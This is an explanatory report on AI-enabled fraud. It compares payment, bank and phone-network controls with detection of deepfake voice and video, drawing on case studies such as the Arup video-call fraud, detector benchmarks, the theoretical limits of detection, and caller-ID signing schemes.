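# Stopping AI-enabled fraud: payment, phone and bank controls compared with detection of synthetic content

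## How a scam reaches the money, and where it can be stopped

Fraud is theft by deception, in which the victim hands over money, or the means of getting at it, because someone has lied to them. In AI-enabled fraud, artificial intelligence generates or runs part of the deception, such as a cloned voice, a faked video call or an automated conversation. The schemes are mostly old. Criminals phoned grandparents pretending to be a grandchild in trouble, and emailed accounts departments pretending to be the boss, long before software could imitate either. Software has changed the price of a convincing deception. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites Europol, the EU's police agency, on criminals offering $16,000 for a custom deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person's face or voice). It also cites a trade-press report from March 2026 on $300 toolkits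 for getting past bank security.

Defenders have responded in two ways. Content detection means examining audio, video, images or text to decide whether a machine made them, as when a program checks a caller's voice for signs of cloning. Transaction-layer friction means delays, limits, checks, warnings or blocks on calls, accounts or payments that do not depend on whether the content is synthetic. One example is a bank rule that holds a large transfer to a new payee until the next day.

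### The stages of a scam

Most scams have the same six stages. The fraudster finds a victim, contacts them, convinces them, gets a payment, receives it in an account that is hard to trace back to the fraudster, and moves it on. Generative AI has made some of these stages much cheaper and had little effect on others.

Finding a victim has never cost much, because people publish and companies leak so much personal data. AI helps scammers sort through it. Rachel Hui, a Hong Kong police superintendent, told the public broadcaster RTHK (2025) that offenders had turned to "high-value targets" and had a lot of information about them before sending the first message.

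At the contact stage, AI writes the message or speaks the lines, but someone still has to supply the phone number, email account or advert. The Hong Kong Government reported that police in Hong Kong and Singapore arrested eight people in June 2025 on suspicion of using 400,000 Hong Kong SIM cards to generate scam calls.

The cost of running a scam has fallen most at the stage where the scammer wins the victim's trust. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each tailored to its recipient, as well as cloned voices of relatives in distress and generated celebrity endorsements. Persuading victims used to take a lot of labour, and the same report describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that staff cryptocurrency scams with trafficked people.

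Then the victim has to pay, and AI changes little about how this happens. Someone must still instruct a bank, buy cryptocurrency, read out a card number or hand over cash.

The money usually lands in a mule account, which is used to receive and pass on stolen money. The Hong Kong Government said in June 2025 that most fraud cases in the city relied on such accounts. Police there arrested 2,532 people in the first four months of that year, and about 70 per cent of them were mule account holders. AI gives criminals some help in opening accounts in other people's names. In a related case, the first deepfake case that Hong Kong police solved, a syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 in total.

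Banks and police try to freeze stolen money before criminals pass it through further accounts (which investigators call second-generation mules), send it abroad or convert it. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team pursued $1.16 billion across 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. That rate overstates how well freezing works, since it covers only cases that reached the team in time to be worth pursuing. Total reported losses that year were $20.9 billion.

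A chokepoint is a stage that most scams must pass through and that a few regulated firms control, such as a phone network or a bank transfer. Two cases in the FBI report illustrate why mule accounts are a promising chokepoint. In March 2025 an elderly house buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions, apparently from a title company, and wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was another scam victim, who had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the wire. Neither the freeze nor the recall depended on knowing who wrote the emails or whether AI was used.

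Cryptocurrency makes scam payments harder to stop at the bank. A victim may well start from a bank account, but after the money is converted there is often no receiving bank to call. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total, and in about $659 million of the $893 million that complainants linked to AI.

Laid against the chain, the two kinds of defence cover different ground:

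| Stage | Content detection | Transaction-layer friction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | Little to examine | Little to block |
| Making contact | Filters for synthetic adverts, messages and voices | Call and text blocking, limits on SIM cards, verified numbers |
| Building belief | Detectors running on a live voice or video call | Little, unless the scam needs another phone call |
| Getting the payment | Nothing to examine in a transfer | Delays, limits, payee name checks, warnings |
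| Receiving it in a mule account | Detection of faked faces and documents at account opening | Identity checks, limits on new accounts, shared lists of suspect accounts |
| Moving it on | Nothing to examine | Holds, freezes and recalls |

Governments generally combine detection with other controls. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reports in *Capabilities to detect and prevent communications of real-time deepfake impersonations* (2026) that Singapore requires designated online services to detect and remove scam deepfakes and is introducing a single number prefix for official calls. The prefix gives people a reason to distrust any "official" who calls from another number, but it does not identify synthetic voices.

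### Why a login check does not help

Banks classify fraud by who gave the payment instruction. Unauthorised fraud happens without the account holder's consent, as when a thief uses a stolen card or logs in with a stolen password. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into making the transfer. The definition in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, covers payments that go to someone other than the person the payer intended, and payments that go to the intended person for a purpose the criminal lied about.

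Passwords, one-time codes and fingerprint scans check that the person giving the instruction is the customer. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the scammer tricks the real customer into making the payment, perhaps while staying on the phone, so the customer passes these checks and a stronger login would not help. The useful warning signs are in the payment, such as its size, a payee the customer has never paid before, or a receiving account opened last week.

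Login checks still matter. UK fraud losses came to £1.3 billion in 2025, and Frontier Economics attributes only about £461 million of that to APP scams over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. Criminals also use AI for unauthorised fraud. In an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* page, the UK government said they had adopted it to impersonate customers and take over their accounts. Detecting synthetic speech matters a great deal when a bank accepts a caller's voice as proof of identity. Authorised and unauthorised fraud also overlap in practice, because many account takeovers start with a caller who poses as the bank's support staff and persuades the customer to reveal their credentials.

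### The Arup case

Arup is a British engineering company, known for the Sydney Opera House. In January 2024 a member of staff in its Hong Kong office received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office, with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. At a police briefing that RTHK (2024) reported on 4 February, officers said the clerk was the only real person on the call. The clerk then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, for a total of HK$200 million. Arup's name came out in May, when the company confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images; the magazine put the loss at $25.6 million. (Jagtiani and colleagues give it as HK$25 million, which is an eighth of the police figure.)

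In *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a Hong Kong Government written reply of June 2024, the Secretary for Security said police believed the fraudsters had made the video conference beforehand from public video clips and recordings. The fake chief financial officer gave his orders, then ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent the rest of the instructions by instant message. There was no interaction during the meeting, so an unexpected question might have stopped the fraud.

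The employee had doubts at first but put them aside after the call. An Arup spokesperson told Kathleen Magramo of CNN that none of the company's internal systems were compromised. So, as far as is publicly known, the bank received genuine instructions from a genuine employee.

Several controls could have stopped the fraud at different points. Before the call, a company rule to ring head office on a known number would have exposed it. A check with head office did expose it, but only after the money had gone. During the call, a detector would have helped only if it was running on the clerk's machine, flagged the video, and convinced the clerk to doubt the faces of several apparent colleagues. There were more opportunities after the call. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the transfers took place within a week. They averaged about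 HK$13 million each, and the five receiving accounts took in an average of HK$40 million apiece. A hold on the first payment to each new payee, or a second approver outside the clerk's chain of command, would have had many chances to catch something. Whether the sums looked strange to the receiving banks depends on what those accounts normally handled.

### The Singapore case

A case from March 2025 began in nearly the same way, but police recovered more than S$670,000. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives a day-by-day account. On 24 March the finance director of a multinational received a WhatsApp message about a restructuring of the regional business from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then telephoned to stress confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.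 On 25 March he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a local corporate mule account, whose controllers moved more than US$494,000 of it to Hong Kong.

On 27 March the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, which made him suspicious. He alerted HSBC, which alerted the police Anti-Scam Centre. The centre traced the money and contacted its counterpart in Hong Kong. By 28 March Hong Kong police had withheld the full amount transferred there, and Singapore police had seized the roughly US$5,000 remaining in the mule account.

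The measures that worked in this case all took effect after the payment, and none depended on identifying a deepfake. They succeeded partly through luck, because the criminals left the money in Hong Kong for a day or more and their greed gave them away early enough. They also required officials to act quickly. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Quarterly Scam Losses by Typology from 2023 to 2025* (2025), local banks usually freeze an account within hours or a day of a police order.

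A 24-hour hold might not have stopped the transfer. The victim realised the next day that it was a scam because the criminals demanded a second payment, and patient criminals would presumably have waited for the first to clear before demanding a second. A payee name check, in which the bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account, would have caught a false name. It would not have helped if the fraudsters had given the mule company's real name and a story about why that company was handling the deal.

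A hold gives somebody time to ask about the payment. The non-disclosure agreement was meant to prevent such questions, so a delay is weaker on its own than when combined with a call to a second person at the company. Jagtiani and colleagues argue for deliberate delay because some executive impersonations produce a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. The Hong Kong and Singapore frauds ran for days. Delay would probably have helped there too, but the victims already had time to check and did not use it.

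Scammers have kept using this format. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May a loss of at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom call with a deepfake of Singapore's prime minister, which again followed a WhatsApp message and an email. After that case, the Singapore Police Force advised people to consider what a caller wants as well as to look for signs of manipulation in the picture and sound (*Footage from Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation of Senior Government Officials*, 2026). Considering what the caller wants will stay useful for longer, for reasons related to detector accuracy.

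### Why nobody knows how much fraud uses AI

The best official figures on AI-related scams come from the FBI, whose 2025 report was the first to count them (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It lists 22,364 complaints with a link to AI, or 2.2 per cent of the 1,008,597 total, and $893.3 million in losses, or 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion total.

These shares are hard to interpret because they depend on what victims noticed. Victims don't suspect a good voice clone, and the FBI warns that cloned and real voices "can sound nearly identical". Investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment scams came to over $8 billion. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not prove it, because scams that used no AI would also be missing from the AI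 total. The shares could also overstate AI's role, since the FBI counts complaints "reporting AI-related information", which might include a pitch for fake shares in an AI company.

UK figures are much smaller and hard to reconcile. AI-enabled fraud made up 0.2 per cent of cases at the national reporting service in 2025, and the government thinks it "almost certain" that the true number is much higher. The City of London Police counted 193 reports in 2024–25 in which victims identified AI, and 956 in 2025–26, with losses rising from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Yet a minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put losses at £4.55 million for the calendar year 2024. Either most of those losses fell in the first three months of the year or the two counts followed different rules.

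Police elsewhere have mostly chosen not to count scams that use AI. Singapore's force does not track AI-generated content in scams because identifying it takes forensic work that may be inconclusive and that an investigation may not need, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026). Hong Kong does count deepfake scams, and the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports none among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026. A month after that paper, however, the city's Commercial Crime Bureau said that investment fraudsters usually use AI-generated advertisements and websites, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026). Investment fraud made up about half of all fraud losses in the period.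 Both statements can be true if "deepfake" means only an imitation of a particular person.

So zero, 0.2 per cent and 2.2 per cent mainly reflect how each authority keeps its records. National fraud totals, which governments use to judge a new phone or bank rule, cover scams of every kind. If total losses fall after such a rule, AI-enabled losses could have fallen faster than the rest, or grown.

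## Detecting synthetic voice and video

Singapore's police need forensic work to tell synthetic content from real, but more than a dozen companies now sell software that they say can do so in about a second. Published results for detectors range from worse than chance to three errors in 4,524 clips. Much of that difference comes from how closely the fakes in the test resemble those each detector was trained on.

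### How a detector works

To build a detector, developers train a neural network on recordings they know to be real or fake, adjusting it repeatedly until it gives the fakes high scores and the real recordings low ones. The network learns features without being told what to look for. These features are numerical summaries of a recording that happen to separate the two groups in the training data. A feature might reflect how the frequencies in a voice change from moment to moment, or how skin texture varies between video frames, but the developers often cannot say what it corresponds to.

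Few current detectors are trained entirely from scratch. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used a two-part voice detector. Wav2Vec 2.0, a general-purpose network that learned the structure of speech from unlabelled audio, extracts features from a recording, and AASIST uses those features to separate real voices from fake ones. Video detectors also often start from general-purpose image networks. Some score individual frames and average the results, while temporal detectors also analyse how the picture changes over time.

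After training, the detector gives each new recording a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The score may not be a probability, even if it looks like one. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a teacher whose text detector displays "98% AI-generated", and points out that the number could be a rescaled score, a percentile, or the fraction of the text that looks machine-made. According to Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the company BitMind does not convert its detector's raw scores into probabilities. The scores match the true odds reasonably well on clean images and much less well on heavily altered ones.

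### How to measure one

The sensitivity of a detector is the share of fakes it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives five real voices the scores 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70, and five cloned voices the scores 40, 60, 80, 85 and 90:

| Threshold | Clones caught (sensitivity) | Real voices flagged (false-positive rate) |
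|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 55 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Researchers use two measures of a detector's accuracy that do not depend on choosing a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. In the example, that threshold is 55 and the equal error rate is 20 per cent. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real recording. Here the clone scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

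A bank can flag only a small share of its genuine customers, so it cares mostly about how many fakes a detector catches when false alarms are rare. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and can hide poor results at the strict ones. Miyachi and Uys, who both work for BitMind, tested the company's detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media. On the videos it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial rival. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of real videos, it caught 24 per cent of the fakes.

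A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whose recordings it checks. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of them as AI-generated. Another group built detectors for the essays of one particular exam and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. A voice detector trained on few recordings with a certain accent, or from bad phone lines, could make the same kind of mistake as the general-purpose text detectors. The share of its alarms that are false will also depend on how rare fakes are among the calls it checks.

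### Video

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested how well detectors work on clips from current video generators. They took 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio, and had an AI model describe each one. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, among them Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, turned the descriptions into 2,420 fake clips. Some fakes started from the first frame of the real clip as well as the description. Each fake shows roughly the same scene as a real clip, so a detector cannot do well just by using differences in subject matter.

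Nine recent detectors, run on the DF26 clips without retraining, scored AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70. They had scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on CelebDF++, a benchmark of older kinds of fake (face swaps and animated faces). The detector that did best on CelebDF++ fell from 0.94 to 0.50 on DF26, which is no better than chance.

Some results were worse than guessing. The Effort detector scored 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real footage. All nine detectors had trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They presumably learned to detect the traces left when software alters a face in real footage, and a wholly generated scene has none.

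People also did badly on DF26. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent clips from DF26 and two other collections. They recognised 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes, against 74.5 per cent of those in CelebDF++. The volunteers called only 24 per cent of the real DF26 clips fake, whereas guessing would have given the same rate for real and fake clips. Shykula and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling the result barely above chance.

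For one generator, though, the open-source LTX 2.3, people spotted 25 per cent of the fakes it made from a real first frame, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged real footage. Three of the nine detectors reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips. So software can find traces that people cannot see, even when trained on the wrong material.

The researchers behind DF26 tested how much of the detectors' collapse was due to their seven-year-old training data. They retrained the best detector on DF26's podium clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo, and tested it on the webcam and studio clips. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, although it was trained on neither. On Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a second generator hardly changed the average, and retraining on a third lowered it. New training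 data therefore fixed much of the failure, but the researchers could not have known in advance which clips would do so, and a bank or employer does not know which generator a criminal will use.

The DF26 clips also differ from a scam call in that they last five seconds, have no sound, and show nobody answering a question. A real call gives a detector more evidence, including whether the lips match the voice, though video conferencing software compresses the picture. DF26 doesn't cover the selfie videos that some banks ask for when customers open accounts. Its clips may be more like the apparently pre-made video in the Arup fraud than a live face swap.

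Miyachi and Uys report that open-source detectors lost 45 to 50 per cent of their AUROC when testers moved them from academic benchmarks to Deepfake-Eval-2024, and that no commercial system in that test reached 90 per cent accuracy. Those scores are out of date because both the generators and the detectors have changed, but DF26 showed a similar drop with newer software.

BitMind continually retrains its detector, using the results of an open competition to build each new version. The competition rewards some participants for producing new fakes and others for detecting them. Miyachi and Uys report that later versions raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 on videos from generators that an earlier version had not trained on. BitMind was testing its own product, but the result fits the retraining experiment in DF26, and both suggest that a detector's value to customers depends on regular updates.

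### Voice

Detectors of synthetic speech have held up much better, at least on clean recordings. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which players heard an English clip, decided whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on genuine speech and the output of 138 systems that read text aloud or turn one voice into another. Müller had run the same game in 2021 with 472 people and 13 systems.

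| Share judged correctly | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People, on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People, on genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector, all clips | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The detector scored below its average on the newest kinds of system. It scored 83.7 per cent on systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text, and 84.7 per cent on diffusion systems, which start from noise and refine it into speech. Fakes from older designs were easier to detect and raised the average. The detector was trained on a mix of public and internal data, and the test clips came from public collections, so its training data may have included some of the test voices.

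Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and a detector for them. The paper lists this affiliation under his name, and I see no sign that it distorted the results, but the company gains from a finding that software outperforms human listeners.

People's accuracy on fakes hardly changed in five years, but their trust in genuine speech fell. Müller and Choong read this as growing scepticism towards all recordings. Some of the fall may instead come from the recordings used, because two of the three collections of genuine speech in the 2026 game date from after the 2021 study and may sound stranger. The players also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike a person answering the phone. If the scepticism is real, it is a problem for banks, because customers may not believe them when they ring to warn that a payment looks like a scam.

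Companies that sell voice detectors tend to advertise about 99 per cent accuracy, each measured on its own test set. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, set up a common test in May 2026 and explained in its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* that no two of the vendors' figures were comparable. The test has 4,524 English clips, half genuine and half from current voice generators, and only Podonos knows which are which.

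The second release of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, published in June, tested 16 detectors. The seven commercial ones scored between 71 and 98 per cent. The nine that anyone can download scored between 47.6 and 62.9 per cent, where guessing would score 50. One of them labelled every clip as fake and so scored exactly 50 per cent. Podonos had first attributed the downloadable models' low scores to training data from 2019, which predates modern voice cloning, but the models it later added, trained on newer academic collections, did no better.

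That gap has since narrowed for one downloadable model. Podonos reported later in the year that the model had scored above 95 per cent, and by October, 13 of the 28 systems on Podonos's list had done so. The October table appears in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a report by the company that came top. Neural Defend's detector made three errors in 4,524 clips. The successful downloadable model scored 95.8 per cent, and the other ten downloadable models scored between 47.6 and 70.5 per cent. A small bank or phone app developer that picks a free detector without checking it will therefore most likely get one that barely works.

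Detectors with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. In the June table, Corsound AI missed 23.1 per cent of the clones but flagged only 1.0 per cent of the genuine voices. Reality Defender missed 3.6 per cent of the clones but flagged 53.7 per cent of the genuine voices, which would make it useless on a customer phone line at that setting. Podonos tests each system at its vendor's default threshold, so either product might do better at a different setting.

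There are reasons to discount the top scores somewhat. Vendors now run their own detectors on the clips, send Podonos the answers, and see their results before deciding whether to publish them. The genuine speech comes from three public collections, so a developer may have trained on the same recordings. Resemble AI, which led the first two tables, has also used Podonos to evaluate one of its voice models.

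For phone fraud, the bigger gap in the evidence is how well detectors work on phone audio. An ordinary line cuts off the high and low frequencies of a voice and compresses the rest. Podonos has prepared versions of its clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but according to Selvarajan and colleagues it had published no results for them by the time of their report. Neural Defend says its detector stays above 99.6 per cent accuracy in 12 compression and telephone conditions on a different public test. No independent result yet confirms this for the phone versions of the Podonos clips.

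### The limit on any detector

Better training can close some of these gaps, but detection accuracy has a limit that no training can raise, which depends on how much the fakes differ from real samples. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for text, but its theorem holds for any two kinds of data, so it also covers voices.

The theorem uses total variation (TV), which is the largest difference any test could achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of real recordings it flags. TV is 0 when fake and real recordings follow exactly the same distribution, and 1 when no recording could have come from both sources.

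It follows at once that a detector's sensitivity can never exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. On the graph of sensitivity against false-positive rate, the best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV and climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1. The area lost above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and cloned voices is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. On a phone line, a detector set to flag 1 per cent of genuine callers could then catch at most 21 per cent of the clones. Catching 90 per cent at the same setting would require a TV of at least 0.89.

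Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and cloned voices on a phone line, but test results give a lower bound for particular collections. Neural Defend's detector caught nearly every clone in the Podonos set while flagging 0.1 per cent of the genuine clips, which is possible only if TV in that set is close to 1. In DF26, the AUROC of 0.97 on Grok Imagine after retraining requires a TV of at least 0.75. The theorem therefore does not explain why detectors first failed on the Grok Imagine clips, since they missed differences that were there.

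Sadasivan and colleagues expect the ceiling to fall as generators improve. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, but their experiments support it for language models, since larger models produced text closer to human text. It is less clear whether speech generators are also getting closer to human speech. The lower scores on newer systems in the listening study are consistent with that trend, but they could equally come from gaps in the detector's training.

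Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the ceiling applies to a single sample, and a detector can often collect more. As independent samples accumulate, the total variation distance between a collection of fake samples and a collection of real ones approaches 1, unless the two kinds have identical distributions. The number of samples required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance means collecting about four times as many. In one of their experiments, giving a simple text classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

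A hypothetical weak test that flags 60 per cent of cloned clips and 40 per cent of genuine ones is right 60 per cent of the time on a single clip. Taking the majority result from 25 independent clips raises its accuracy to about 85 per cent, and using 101 clips raises it to about 98 per cent. If each clip lasts five seconds, 25 clips require about two minutes of speech and 101 require more than eight.

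Successive clips from one phone call are not independent samples, because they share a speaker, a generator, a microphone and a line. If the detector misclassifies the first clip because the clone is unusually good, it will probably misclassify the next one for the same reason. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that dependence between samples increases the number required, and in the extreme case, where every clip repeats the same evidence, a hundred clips are no better than one. Longer calls should still help, but how much has to be measured on real calls. Detection also has to finish before the victim pays.

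Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since one concerns how close fake and real have become and the other how much evidence the detector gets. On a phone call, both are partly outside the defender's control, because the criminal chooses the generator and can hang up early. The phone line also filters both the genuine voice and the clone, which can make them more alike but not less. A phone company is better placed than the person who answers, because it can pool evidence from many calls by the same source and examine what callers say as well as how they sound.

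### Watermarks and signed provenance

If natural differences between real and fake content are shrinking, the makers of generators can add an artificial one. A watermark is a faint pattern that the generator builds into everything it produces and a matching detector can find. In audio, it might be a slight change to the signal that listeners do not notice. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can push the total variation between real and generated content close to 1, so the ceiling no longer limits detection of content that carries the watermark.

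Experiments on text show how watermarking works and how it can fail. The generator favours words from a secret, constantly changing list, and a detector that knows the secret counts how often they appear. On passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detector caught 99.8 per cent of the watermarked text at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. After a second program had reworded the text five times, the detector caught less than 20 per cent. The researchers also imitated the pattern in text of their own, which the detector attributed to the model. Speech watermarks work on different principles and may be harder or easier to damage, so these figures do not apply directly to them.

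With signed provenance, a camera, an editing program or an AI generator attaches a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since, and seals the record with a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the file after signing. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature proves who vouched for the file, which a detector cannot do, but it does not prove that what the file shows is true.

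Watermarks and signatures both fail against fraud because the criminal decides whether the file has one. Three of the seven generators in DF26 are open-source, and someone can run a generator on their own computer without any company adding a watermark or signature. The victim can infer almost nothing from an unmarked file, because nearly all genuine voicemails and home videos are unmarked too. An ordinary phone call also transmits only sound, so any record attached to the file is lost.

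Watermarks can still help an AI company recognise output from its own service, and they will catch criminals who use such a service carelessly. Signatures are more useful where people have learned to expect them. If a company's executives only join meetings through verified accounts, staff have a reason to distrust a chief financial officer who appears on an unverified one, just as Singapore's single prefix for official calls gives people a reason to distrust supposedly official calls without it. Because this kind of check verifies the caller's identity, it works equally well against a human impersonator who uses no AI.

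## Controls in phone networks

Phone companies can assess a call without analysing the voice, because every ordinary call comes with a number. But callers can often choose which number the recipient sees.

### How callers fake a number

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains how number spoofing works in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026). Phone companies pass two numbers to each other with every call. The Network Number shows where the call came from, and the Presentation Number appears on the recipient's screen. The two usually match, but a call centre may want to show the number of the firm it works for, and a plumber ringing from home may want to show a business line. Modern phone systems let callers change the Presentation Number for this reason, and scammers use the same feature to show a number that belongs to someone else.

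If the fake number matches an entry in the recipient's contacts, the phone shows that person's name, which makes a cloned voice easier to believe. Even an unfamiliar number can help a fraudster get the call answered. In Ofcom's survey of February 2026, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unknown UK mobile number, compared with 17 per cent for a withheld number and 8 per cent for a number with an unfamiliar foreign code.

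### Signed caller identity in the United States

American phone companies sign calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for repairing it. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital token containing the caller's number, the company's own name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the token cryptographically, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature with a published key to learn who vouched for the number.

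| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of these calls that were robocalls, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, as when a call arrives from abroad | 7.8% |

The last column comes from TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which is based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus's software. Robocalls are automated calls, some of which are legal.

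Phone companies feed the grades from signing into software that decides which calls to block or label as suspicious, so the grades are useful only if they are present and accurate. They are often absent because signing works only on internet-based networks, and a call that crosses older equipment can lose its token. TransNexus found that 54.8 per cent of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded.

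Dishonest or careless grades are harder to fix, because each phone company grades its own customers' calls. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

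Calls graded A were about a fifth as likely to be robocalls as calls graded C, but an A is not enough reason to trust a call. A is by far the most common grade, and the TransNexus figures imply that about four in ten signed robocalls had it. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71 per cent of their signed calls.

The FCC wants to write the grades into law and specify the evidence a company needs before it gives an A. It also wants STI-GA, the industry body that governs the scheme, to act sooner against companies that misuse it. According to STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), many companies left or joined the list of authorised signers in 2025, but this was a result of FCC enforcement and other orders. To the FCC's knowledge, STI-GA has never removed any of the firms that issue signing certificates.

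Even with perfect grading, a scammer who rents a number properly would get an A. Signing can help people identify a spoofed number but does not tell them who is calling, as the FCC acknowledged in *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025). Criminals can also use a SIM box, a device full of SIM cards that passes calls into a mobile network as if they came from ordinary subscribers. TNS, a company that sells call analysis to carriers, gives SIM boxes as one reason to trust an A less.

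There is no good estimate of how much fraud STIR/SHAKEN has prevented. Since 2022 the FCC has judged it by how well it authenticates numbers. INCOMPAS and CCA, two telecoms trade associations, wrote in *INCOMPAS CCA Joint Comments Stir Shaken Triennial Review* (2025) that illegal robocalls remained "persistently high" despite widespread use of STIR/SHAKEN.

### Blocking spoofed numbers in the UK

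The UK has no signing scheme like the American one, and Ofcom has concentrated on calls that enter the country from abroad. Landlines are fixed in place, so a call from abroad that shows a UK landline number is suspicious. Ofcom's guidance, in force in its current form since January 2025, tells phone companies to block such calls, with a few exceptions. Ofcom also keeps a Do Not Originate list of bank and public-body numbers that are never used for outgoing calls, and phone companies can block any call that shows one of them.

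BT, the largest UK phone company, had started blocking such calls earlier. It said that it stopped up to one million a day in the first month, and that it received very few complaints about genuine calls being blocked. The major phone companies together now block about 1 per cent of all calls entering their networks.

These counts of blocked calls don't show that losses fell. A scammer's software can redial the same household at almost no cost, so a million blocked calls might represent many protected people or a few machines that keep calling. The count also rises when scammers make more calls. Ofcom estimates that phone scams cost victims roughly £200 million a year, but it scaled up 2023 bank data with survey ratios to get that figure, a method too rough to show the effect of one rule.

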